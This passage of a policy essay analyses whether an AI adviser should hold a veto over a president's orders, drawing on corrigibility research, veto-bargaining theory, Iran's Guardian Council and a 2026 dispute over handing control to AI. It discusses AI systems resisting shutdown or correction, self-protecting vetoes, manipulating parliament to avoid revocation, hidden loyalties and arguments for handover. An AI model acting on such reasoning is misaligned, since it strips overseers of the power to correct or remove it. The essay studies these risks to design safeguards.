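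Setting both scores at 10, a method called *utility indifference*, removes both temptations here. For a veto, the lapse rule would affect the balance, because an adviser built to prevent abuses loses more by shutting down if the orders it blocked then take effect. But Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that an indifferent AI may have no reason to maintain equipment it uses only to shut down, or to avoid building other systems that ignore the button. They found no existing method that made an AI accept correction in every plausible toy example.

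Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, presents a newer method for constructing corrigible goals, meaning goals that give an AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. In training, the method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected all updates, so the AI gains nothing by actually avoiding one. In tests with simple navigation puzzles and language models writing code, the systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came. These results are encouraging, but the navigation puzzles did not include a president trying to tamper with the system. The law would still have to define which updates are proper.

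### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt define a variant of corrigibility that depends on how the AI behaves rather than on what it intends. In their model, the AI acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI then acts again and either shuts down or doesn't. *H* = 0 means the human requests shutdown, *S* = 0 means the AI shuts down, and *U* measures how well things turn out for the human, with zero as a neutral level. The AI is *shutdown instructable* if it has three properties.

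*Obedience* means that the AI always shuts down on request, along with any systems it has created: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that this must hold even for requests the human would not in fact have made, so an AI that obeys only the requests it expects is not obedient. *Vigilance* means that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue would be worse on average than stopping it. The AI must ensure that the human is vigilant. *Caution* means that shutting down does no harm on average, E[*U* if *S* = 0] ≥ 0. Without this requirement, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

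Carey and Everitt prove that the human can expect a result of at least zero from such an AI. The vigilant human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the AI obeys, so it continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which caution guarantees is not negative.

The proof allows some manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human still wouldn't request shutdown because the overall effect is good. Similarly, an adviser that prevents a coup could also nudge parliament into lengthening its list of orders.

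A working off switch is not enough to make the president's adviser obedient. Carey and Everitt think that shutdown should ideally end a system's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. If the adviser's blocks stay in force after shutdown, it still has influence. A self-protecting veto fails on obedience either way, because the adviser may reject the shutdown request.

Vigilance is a particular problem for the parliament-revocable veto. A president sees every refusal because the unsigned order comes back, but parliament may see none of them, especially if the orders are secret. It can't remove a bad adviser for mistakes it never hears about. The statute would have to require that each blocked order go, with the adviser's reasons, to a committee that can call for a vote.

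All three vetoes could fail on caution. If the country no longer has human reviewers who can take over, switching the adviser off will do harm, even if the adviser has never resisted anything.

### Non-obstruction

Carey and Everitt also consider what would happen if the human changed their mind. An AI is *non-obstructive* over a range of goals if the human would do at least as well with the AI running as with it shut down, whichever of those goals they adopted. An AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of goal that leaves the human vigilant. This equivalence doesn't include caution, so people may still be unable to do without a non-obstructive AI.

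Shutting down at the right times is not enough to make an AI non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It works out what the user values, so it still shuts down whenever it should. But a user who just wanted it to follow instructions would be worse off with it than without it. An adviser that blocked every abusive order but ignored everyone's attempts to correct it would be obstructive in the same way.

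A veto that binds the president can't also be non-obstructive towards the president. To bind, it must block some order that the president has come to want, and switching the adviser off must not let the order through. The president is then worse off, in their own judgment, with the adviser running. An outward veto avoids this only because the president can switch the adviser off, which makes it a removable limit that doesn't bind the president. The parliament-revocable veto obstructs the president but not parliament, and a self-protecting veto can obstruct both.

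| Condition | Outward veto | Self-protecting veto | Parliament-revocable veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates correction and shutdown | Yes | No, if the adviser withholds consent | Yes, towards parliament |
| Does not manipulate or deceive | Depends on the AI | Depends on the AI | Depends on the AI |
| Repairs or reports broken safety measures | Possible | Possible, but of little use | Possible |
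| Preserves the ability to correct it | Yes, if the list exempts orders about the adviser | No | Yes, towards parliament |
| Obedience | Yes | No | Yes, towards parliament |
| Vigilance | If the president gets honest reasons | Of little use | If parliament sees the blocked orders |
| Caution | If human reviewers can take over | If human reviewers can take over | If human reviewers can take over |
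| Non-obstruction | Yes | No, towards anyone | Towards parliament, not the president |

The entries assume that the adviser itself is well built and that switching it off ends its blocks.

### The off-switch game

A legal right to switch off the adviser is safer if the adviser has no reason to interfere with it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how such a reason can disappear. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The robot wants what is best for the human but isn't sure whether *U* is positive or negative. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

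Acting is worth the average of *U*, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, waiting is worth at least as much as acting or switching off, and it is worth more than both if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

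Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The three choices are then worth

*act:* 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

*switch off:* 0

*defer to a perfect human:* 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*. Allowing good actions contributes 6(1 − *e*) to the value of deferring and allowing bad ones contributes −8*e*, for a total of 6 − 14*e*. The total is negative when *e* is more than 6/14, or about 0.43, and the robot then does better to switch itself off. Deferring to even a rather unreliable human can be worthwhile because the robot's own judgement is so uncertain.

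A more confident robot tolerates less human error. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so the robot prefers to bypass a human who errs more than about 9.5 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it prefers to bypass a human who has any chance of erring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

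They derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

Δ = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*

where *r* measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as it gets better, and *c* is the probability that the human reverses the robot's best guess. Uncertainty in the robot and good judgement in the human both favour deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result: when the human is not fully rational, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* proves that the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

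Designers can't add unlimited doubt, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes worse choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. In their model, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

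### When the machine stops the human

With a veto, the roles are reversed, so the president proposes an action and the machine decides whether to allow it. The same arithmetic still applies. If 95 per cent of the president's orders are worth +10 and the rest −20, signing them all without a check is worth an average of 8.5 per order. If the machine errs with probability *e*, the average becomes 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so the veto helps only if the machine is wrong less than about 9.5 per cent of the time. The machine has to be more accurate than this if the president's judgement is better.

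But the reason for deferring doesn't carry over well. The robot defers because the human knows what the human wants and the robot doesn't. An adviser may know more than the president about troop movements or infection rates, but it doesn't know the president's aims better than the president does. So the reversed game gives a president a reason to accept correction on facts, but it gives a would-be dictator no reason to accept any correction, since an accurate adviser would block what the dictator wants.

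People propose a veto because the president might be frightened, mistaken or corrupt, which in the game means a high *e*. An adviser whose corrigibility rested on the game's reasoning would therefore have the least reason to let the president switch it off when the veto mattered most. If the president demanded its removal the night after a bombing, the adviser would treat the president much as the car treats the toddler.

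A parliament that has heard witnesses and waited a day may be a better judge, and an adviser that is unsure whether its block was right has the same reason to defer to parliament as the robot has to defer to a competent human. This favours the veto that parliament can revoke, but only while the adviser trusts parliament's judgment. If it concludes that the members are afraid of the president, its reason to defer to them weakens too.

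### When the AI is uncertain about the wrong things

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that all of this relies on the AI having the right kind of uncertainty. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader approach behind the off-switch game, an AI learns what a human values by watching what the human does. If a programming error excludes the right answer from the possibilities the AI considers, no human instruction can lead the AI to it.

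Carey's example has a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on something that only the human knows. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error makes the AI value the risky path at 2 or 54 instead. The faulty AI is unsure which value is right, but both are larger than 1, so it takes the risky path whatever the human orders and however carefully it updates its beliefs. The fault coincides with the −50 outcome in 5 per cent of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

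Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it. If the designers instead hard-code the AI to stop on command, the human can order the safe path and then use the button if the AI disobeys. This yields 1 when the AI works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But if the AI can find a route that avoids the button, the losses return. Utility indifference helps only if avoiding the button lowers the AI's utility, and fails if avoiding it raises that utility even slightly.

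A veto-holding adviser could fail in the same way. Suppose its designer has mistakenly trained it to count every restriction on movement as an attack on democracy. It blocks a quarantine, and parliament votes to remove it. The adviser may be unsure how serious the attack is, but it never considers that there might not be one. It therefore takes the vote as proof that the president has captured parliament, and its uncertainty gives it no reason to accept the vote.

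Revocation must therefore work without the adviser's agreement, as the hard-coded stop does. A countersignature has an advantage over a robot here, because it has force only while the law gives it force. If parliament's vote ends that force immediately, the veto ends whatever the adviser concludes about the vote. The adviser's main way to avoid revocation would then be to influence members of parliament. It might persuade them not to hold the vote, or give them a flattering account of its record, so parliament needs an independent source of information about the adviser.

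### Should an AI have any other goal?

An adviser that blocks abuses seems to need some goal besides accepting correction. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, argue against combining corrigibility with other goals in this way. They propose AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. Almost any other goal would give the AI a reason to resist correction. An AI whose overriding goal is to prevent dictatorship, for example, has a reason to resist anyone who might make it worse at that, including an honest engineer.

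If the designated person is the president, this AI can't hold a meaningful veto. It might warn the president that an order would do terrible harm and check that the president meant it, but its objective would then favour signing. If parliament is designated instead, the veto becomes one of parliament's instructions. The AI blocks the president's detention order because parliament told it to, and stops as soon as parliament tells it to stop. Potham and Harms call the people the AI empowers its "principals", which in this arrangement means the overseer, parliament, rather than the president.

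The weakness is that everything then depends on whom the designers designate. It is also unclear how well the idea works in practice. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal.

Christiano wants an AI that does more for its owner, including helping them make better decisions and clarify what they want. His AI acts on its overseer's *short-term* preferences, one of which is for the AI to remain correctable. An adviser that stops a panicking president might be helping them decide well, but the president's short-term preference is for the adviser to sign. So the AI could argue, ask for a night's delay or remind the president what they said in January, but it could not block the president as part of helping them.

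Christiano is optimistic because a partly corrigible AI might help people make it more corrigible. Even an AI that only roughly understands its overseer can predict that the overseer wants it to turn off when they press the off button, and wants it to understand them better. Christiano contrasts this with an AI that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, where a slight difference in values can make the two adversaries. A veto adviser of that kind would defer to parliament until their first serious disagreement. Potham and Harms's AI and Christiano's could both enforce parliament's veto against the president, but neither would need a self-protecting veto.

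### Does refusing a dictator require an AI that could govern?

Critics of unconditional corrigibility think such deference is itself dangerous. An AI that must obey its overseer, and understands them well, could get its way by influencing what they ask for. An AI that always obeys would also remove a dictator's need for cooperative soldiers and officials.

The complaint about manipulation is a good objection to plain obedience, which is why both formal accounts require more than obedience. Soares and colleagues rule out manipulation directly, and Carey and Everitt require the AI to keep the human vigilant. An AI that controls its overseer's instructions to escape correction is not corrigible under either definition, although Carey and Everitt's permits some other manipulation.

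The complaint about dictators is harder to answer, because a corrigible AI behaves as well or as badly as whoever legitimately controls it. Critics also argue that an AI able to refuse a dictator must understand human values, recognise abuses of power and judge complex situations well, and that people who trust it to do this already trust it enough to govern. In their view, human control then adds nothing, because a good ruler agrees with the AI and the AI overrules a bad one.

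This argument greatly overstates how broad the task of refusing has to be. A pharmacist can recognise a lethal prescription and decline to fill it without being fit to run the hospital. An adviser has to compare only one document with one statute to block an order postponing an election, whereas governing would require it to choose among thousands of possible budgets, treaties and appointments, many of them with no agreed standard of success. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' finding about the drawbacks of uncertainty is consistent with this, since they expect that keeping a machine open to oversight will become harder as its decisions become more complex.

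The consequences of a mistake differ as well. If an AI wrongly refuses to draft an order, an aide can draft it. If it wrongly vetoes the order, the country needs a way to override or revoke the veto. If it governs badly and nobody can remove it, the country has no remedy. Trusting an AI with one of these powers therefore doesn't imply trusting it with the next.

The argument does get stronger as the veto becomes broader. An adviser that may block "any decision contrary to the public interest" needs something close to a complete political philosophy. And if AI systems do most of the state's work and all run on the same model, that model's refusal would stop most of the government's work. The claim is false if a statute limits the adviser to a few specific orders and the state keeps human staff and other suppliers, but a government that neglects these safeguards could make it true.

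Critics also argue that each change of leader carries some risk of producing a dictator who captures the AI, so this becomes almost certain over enough changes, whereas people would have to align a governing AI only once. If the risk were 1 per cent each time and the changes were independent, the chance of at least one such dictator over a hundred changes would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But an AI that governs for centuries will also need new hardware, updates and successors, and each of those carries a risk too. If it never changes, any error in its original values will last as long as it governs.

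Their remedy is an AI that accepts a correction only if its designers, suitably informed, would have intended it. But as Carey's example shows, an AI with a sign error in its values may have a similar error in its picture of what its designers intended, and would then reject the correction it needed. A safer design puts the conditions on the orders that the AI helps with or signs. Before accepting a correction, the AI would need to check only that the instruction comes from its legitimate overseer through the proper procedure, not whether the overseer is right.

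### What developers' rules permit

Developers' published rules for their models make a similar distinction. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to object openly and decline to take part, but not to lie, sabotage or escape to avoid correction. An adviser that returns a detention order unsigned, with its reasons attached, behaves much like an open objector. Its veto goes beyond refusal because nobody else can then carry out the order, but the adviser did not seize this power, because the country's law granted it. The veto also does not interfere with anyone's ability to retrain the adviser or shut it down.

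By contrast, withholding a signature from an order to retrain the adviser would obstruct oversight even if a statute permitted it, assuming that the order came from a legitimate overseer. A government that gave Claude a veto it could use to protect itself would be asking it to do a job that conflicts with its designer's rules. Pretending that a technical fault had delayed an order would also violate corrigibility, however bad the order was, because it would hide the objection.

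OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One of OpenAI's core reasons for having it is that control of AI should not end up with a few people. This principle gives some support to checking a president who commands the state's AI, but it counts equally against a veto that no one other than the designer can remove, because control would then pass from one small group to another.

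These documents may not cover a president's adviser. Askell and Carlsmith wrote Claude's constitution for Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and it states that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A system that countersigns emergency orders could easily be one of those. The constitution also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the ideals it sets out. A government that wants an adviser to refuse openly and accept correction should therefore write both requirements into the contract and make the designer show that the model it supplies meets them.

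## Measuring how much authority the power to block transfers

An adviser that accepts correction could still have great power over the president between corrections. Defenders of a veto can reply that the adviser never rules, because it can only prevent orders, not issue or amend them. Montesquieu made the same distinction between the power to enact and the power to prevent in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748).

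Political scientists have studied how far people get their way when they can only block decisions. The results range from not at all to almost completely, depending largely on details that the drafter of the veto can choose.

### Bargaining with someone who can only say no

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out the basic model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). An official proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that everyone knows in advance. Voters accept any budget they like at least as much as the fallback, so the official proposes his or her favorite among those budgets.

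Suppose the president wants an order that lets police hold suspects without charge for 10 days, and the law currently allows 0. The adviser thinks 4 days would be right and judges any other length by its distance from 4. Since 0 is four days away, the adviser accepts anything from 0 to 8. The president asks for 8 and gets it. (At exactly 8 the adviser has no preference either way, and the model assumes that it signs.)

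With the veto in place, the president gets 8 days, two fewer than without it. That is still twice what the adviser thought right, so Montesquieu's distinction has some force here. But if the law already allows 4 days, the adviser considers every change worse and blocks them all. The same veto then keeps the president at 4 days, six fewer than without it.

In general, if the law allows *q* days and the adviser prefers *a*, the adviser accepts anything between *q* and 2*a* − *q*. With *a* = 4 and a president who wants 10, this gives:

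| Days the law already allows | What the adviser accepts | Result | Days the president loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 2 |

The adviser has the most power when the existing law is already what it would have chosen. If the law allowed 0 days and the adviser preferred 0, it would block every increase. If it preferred 5 or more, it would accept the full 10 days and the veto would change nothing.

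George Tsebelis extended this reasoning to whole political systems in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. Adding one can narrow the range of possible changes or leave it the same, but can't widen it. Suppose a court must also approve the detention order and would accept at most 6 days. The president then gets 6 days whether or not an adviser that would accept 8 also has a veto. A country with strong courts might therefore transfer very little power to an AI by giving it a veto.

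The number of blocked orders is a poor measure of this power. In the first row of the table, the president asks for 8 days, the adviser signs, and the record shows no conflict. A government could truthfully report that its adviser had signed all 200 orders it received, whether the veto was irrelevant or decisive. To tell which, someone would have to know what the president would have ordered without the veto. The president's staff could file an early draft of each order with a parliamentary committee before the adviser sees it, but staff who have worked with the adviser for years may no longer write down what it would reject.

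### Drafting, threats and trades

The president did fairly well in the first example because the president made the proposal. If the adviser instead writes the order and the president can only accept or reject it, the adviser proposes 4 days, and the president accepts because 4 is better than 0. The president loses four more days than under the adviser's veto, and the adviser gets exactly what it wanted.

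Drafting is also one of the first jobs a busy office gives to AI. A president who would never let an AI decide how long people are detained might still let it write the first draft of the order, then have the same model countersign it.

An adviser that can't draft orders may get the same result with a threat. If it announces that it will sign nothing above 4 days and the president believes it, the president asks for 4. In the basic model the president has no reason to believe the threat, because the adviser would rather sign an order for 8 days than leave the limit at 0. Human politicians make such threats credible by building a reputation. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of American presidents, explains how a president can veto one version of a bill to get a better one. Congress doesn't know how much the president would accept, and a veto suggests that the president is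 harder to satisfy than Congress had hoped.

A machine may be better than a politician at sticking to an announced policy. It can apply the same policy to hundreds of orders without getting tired or worrying about the next election, so the president has good reason to believe it will do what it announces.

The adviser could also use its veto over one decision to influence another. If floods make a military deployment urgent, an adviser that is free to bargain could withhold its signature until the president cuts the defence budget. This would give it some control over the budget, even though the budget isn't on the list of decisions that need its signature. A short list gives the adviser fewer chances to make such demands without restricting what it can ask for.

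The remedy is to make the adviser approve or reject each order by a stated rule. Suppose the statute allows detention orders of up to 6 days if they name each person and the act each is suspected of. The adviser must sign every order that meets these conditions and reject all others. The president can then obtain a 6-day order whether the law previously allowed 0 days or 4, and whatever the adviser thinks of the policy. Parliament chose the 6-day limit, so most of the power the president lost has gone to parliament.

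The adviser decides whatever the wording leaves open. If the statute's limit is "no longer than a week" and it is unclear whether weekends count, the adviser may be able to add a day or two. If the limit is "no longer than necessary", the adviser may decide almost everything. Before the veto takes effect, a drafter can estimate how much is left open by giving the same fifty sample orders to several lawyers and counting how often they disagree. Those disagreements are roughly the decisions the adviser would make for itself.

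A rule against bargaining should still let the adviser explain a refusal. The adviser should say which condition an order fails so that the president can fix the order, but it shouldn't offer to sign in return for something the statute doesn't require.

### When a block changes what happens

Some vetoes let their holders create new policy. In 2023, Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, used his power to veto parts of a spending bill on a provision that let school districts raise more money per pupil each year until 2024–25. He struck out the "20" and the hyphen, which changed the end date to 2425 and extended the increases by four centuries. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2025. An AI adviser allowed to delete words from an order could also create new policy, so it should have to accept or reject each order as a whole.

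Whoever can veto the end of a measure can keep it in force. In August 1990 the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this a "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). Most of the sanctions lasted until May 2003, although some permanent members had wanted to ease them years earlier.

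For the president's list, this means that an order to release detainees or send troops back to barracks should never need the adviser's signature. Otherwise the adviser could keep people in prison by withholding consent. Emergency measures should also expire on a set date, and extending them should require the adviser's signature, as the original order did. If the adviser doesn't sign, the country then returns to ordinary law.

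### When doing nothing is the disaster

Alexander Hamilton defended the American president's veto in *Federalist* No. 73 (1788). He granted that a power to prevent bad laws is also a power to prevent good ones, but he thought the loss would be small because keeping things as they are was more likely to do good than harm.

This is a reasonable view of most legislation, but in an emergency the situation keeps changing while an action is blocked. Suppose an infection has reached 1,000 people and doubles every three days. The president orders a quarantine, the adviser blocks it as detention without charge, and the argument takes nine days. By then 8,000 people are infected. By blocking the quarantine, the adviser chose a much larger epidemic, because that was the only alternative.

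Whether a block is safe depends on what happens once the action is stopped. An engineer can reasonably design a lift to stop when a sensor fails, because people in a stationary lift are usually safe, but a pilot whose controls lock in mid-air is in danger. Before adding a type of order to the list that the AI can block, a drafter should consider what state the country would be in a week after a mistaken block. Like the earlier calculations on wrong blocks, this test supports letting the AI block orders to suspend the legislature but not orders for disaster relief.

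The danger of inaction also affects bargaining, since in Romer and Rosenthal's model the official can get more when the fallback is worse. They later studied school budgets in Oregon, where some districts would have had to close schools if voters rejected the budget. To keep the schools open, voters in those districts may accept a larger budget than they want.

A president could use the same method against an adviser that weighs consequences. The president could wait until a river is about to flood, then submit one order that sends soldiers to help and also allows them to break up demonstrations in the capital. An adviser that cares about the flood victims would sign. One bound by a fixed rule can't be pressured this way, but it would reject the whole order, and people may drown while the president's lawyers write another. Requiring a separate order for each measure would largely solve the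 problem, because the adviser could sign the flood deployment and reject the order on demonstrations.

### Iran's Guardian Council

Control over who may hold office can matter more than control over what officeholders do. Iran's Guardian Council has had both. Under the constitution, the Supreme Leader appoints six clerics to the twelve-member council. Parliament elects the other six members, who are lawyers, from nominees of the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints. The council can't write laws, but it reviews every bill that parliament passes and returns those it considers contrary to Islam or the constitution.

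The council also supervises elections. In 1991 it interpreted this duty to include the right to approve or reject candidates. For the 2021 presidential election, 592 people registered and the council approved seven. Before the 2020 parliamentary election, it rejected thousands of candidates, including about 90 sitting members.

In the detention example, the adviser faced a president who wanted 10 days. If it could also decide who stands for president, it could exclude everyone who wanted more than 5. It would then sign every detention order it received, and no conflict would be visible because it had already kept the candidates it disagreed with off the ballot.

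The council has also used its veto to protect its own powers. In 2003 parliament passed a bill, backed by President Mohammad Khatami, that would have curbed the council's screening of candidates. The council reviewed the bill like any other and rejected it. Iran did have a way around the council's objections to legislation, because Ayatollah Khomeini, then Supreme Leader, had created the Expediency Council in 1988 to settle disputes between the Guardian Council and parliament. But the Leader appoints that body too, so it offers little independence from him.

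None of this gave the Guardian Council complete control. The council let Khatami run for president in 1997, and he beat the establishment's preferred candidate. Much of the power it exercised also belonged to its members' patron, the Leader, and an AI adviser's designer might hold a similar position. Still, the council had great influence over Iranian politics without drafting any laws. An AI veto should therefore never extend to the eligibility of candidates, the appointment of judges or the membership of any body that can override or revoke it. A clause barring "enemies of democracy" from office would give the adviser much more power than the rest of the list combined, even though it might seem a natural addition to a veto against coups.

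### The God Machine

A defender of the veto might say that these examples involve vague standards, and that a machine limited to preventing terrible acts would leave everyone else free. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagine such a machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intentions. When someone is about to commit murder or another gravely immoral act, it changes that person's mind without their noticing. It ignores petty lies and minor cheating.

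Savulescu and Persson argue that the machine would restrict people's freedom only slightly. Someone who never decides to kill anyone acts for their own reasons, just as they would if the machine didn't exist. A would-be murderer loses some freedom, but freedom is one value among several, and the victim's life matters too. People who choose to connect themselves to the machine are binding themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he asked to be tied to the mast.

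John Harris, whose earlier criticism of moral enhancement the paper answers, thinks this gives up something essential. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he defends the freedom to do wrong, which he calls the "freedom to fall" after Milton, arguing that doing right has little merit if a person could not have done wrong.

This objection is much weaker against a veto over a president. Detaining people without charge is a power of office rather than a personal freedom, and courts and parliaments already limit it. The veto also doesn't control what the president thinks. If the adviser refuses to sign an order to jail the opposition, the president can still want it and argue for it in public, and voters can respond at the next election.

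Robert Sparrow's *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2014) raises a more relevant problem. It draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Sparrow argues that the God Machine could make people unfree in this sense even if it interfered only with immoral choices, because some people would hold power over others.

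An AI veto puts citizens at risk as well as the president. If the adviser blocks whatever it considers gravely immoral, everyone depends on where it sets that threshold and on whoever can move it. On Pettit's account, interference doesn't dominate people if they can contest and control it. An adviser that applies a published statute, gives its reasons and answers to parliament comes much closer to meeting that condition than one that applies its own standard of grave wrong, even if both would currently block the same orders.

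### The 2026 dispute over handover

In autumn 2026, a public argument began about *handover*, in which humans give AI control over their future. This would give AI far more power than a veto does. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes an extensive version, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions.

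The essayist Scott Alexander defended handover in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). According to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the essay distinguishes handover from "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans as rulers even at humans' expense. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think those interests might be best served by aligned AI in positions of control. Aligned AI here means AI that reliably wants what is good for people. Alexander finds this view plausible and describes five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Night Watchman" recalls the night-watchman state of political theory, which does little besides protect people from violence. In the "God" version, people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

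An essay in Forethought's newsletter makes a moral argument for handing off to AI that reflects on philosophy. It argues that such AI would be more likely than the default course of events to reach the right answers to important moral questions, and less likely than humans to commit a moral catastrophe. It addresses the objection that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that the default course might disenfranchise far more beings, including digital minds.

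Others see handover as a last resort. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. He would welcome a better plan.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, criticises both the enthusiasts and the resigned. She writes that it is unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean afterwards, or when most of humanity would have consented. The "God" version has a gap on consent. Alexander's condition is that "we" satisfy ourselves that the AI is aligned, but a few hundred people at one company could be satisfied while everybody else had no say. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of the view. Teslo based this on conversations, after three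 weeks in San Francisco, so it is only a rough impression.

On 25 November, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

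Rival executives publicly took the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with" handing society over to AI. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference in November he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

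The same day, Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and called the suggestion absurd. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if another arrangement were more efficient. He said the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" as marketing while building much the same products. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

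Not all critics believed Amodei's denial that he supports AI handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the project of building machines to replace people, so calling for democratic control of the results doesn't make the project democratic.

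The remarks Mills quotes support something narrower than rule by AI. Amodei has said that AI should make some decisions where lives are at stake, but also that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic employees' beliefs are harder to judge, because the evidence comes from unnamed people and the article doesn't report how many hold the view.

In a statement published on 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would include human oversight and independent checks.

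### Between advice and handover

Amodei distinguishes governing from completing a task, but the distinction doesn't make clear which of the two a veto is. Checking an order against a statute is a task, much like reviewing a contract, but the result determines what a government may do to its citizens. A veto over emergency orders therefore gives an AI a small share in governing, even if the work is routine.

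The veto transfers a small amount of authority, and how small depends on the choices the bargaining model highlights. The president's adviser described so far can stop four kinds of order. The president decides when to act, writes the orders and runs everything else, and voters choose the president. An adviser that only gives opinions has no formal power to stop orders. Under the handover Redwood Research describes, AI would set the strategy and build the next generation of AI, so the president might have little left to decide.

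A series of modest-looking amendments could move a veto towards a handover of power. Parliament might let the adviser draft orders to save time, then let it suggest compromises, then replace a strict rule with "the public interest" because the rule had produced a foolish result. If Parliament later asked the adviser to screen candidates and approve its own replacement, the adviser would control much of what government did without having issued an order. The law's drafters could slow this by requiring a separate vote, by the same majority that created the veto, for any change that widens the list or gives the adviser more discretion.

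The wording of Burnham's principle doesn't specify which humans must stay in control, so a narrow veto that parliament can withdraw may satisfy it. An irrevocable veto would violate it, because people would permanently lose control over those four kinds of order, even though they still governed everything else.

The pressure to widen the veto may be greatest if the veto works. Mills reports that supporters of giving AI more authority point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If the adviser goes ten years without a serious mistake, somebody will make the same case for letting it block budgets. But ten good years of checking detention orders against a statute would be very weak evidence that the adviser could judge a budget, because there is no such agreed standard for budgets.

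## Finding out who controls the AI that holds the veto

A law can name an AI adviser as the holder of a veto, but a company makes the adviser, chooses the data and feedback used to train it, and may later replace it with a new version. If those choices determine which orders the adviser signs, the company holds part of the veto.

A designer could gain this power by choosing the values it trains into the adviser, by updating the adviser later, or by running the computers that host the adviser. An employee could also build in a hidden loyalty without the company's knowledge.

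### Values set in training

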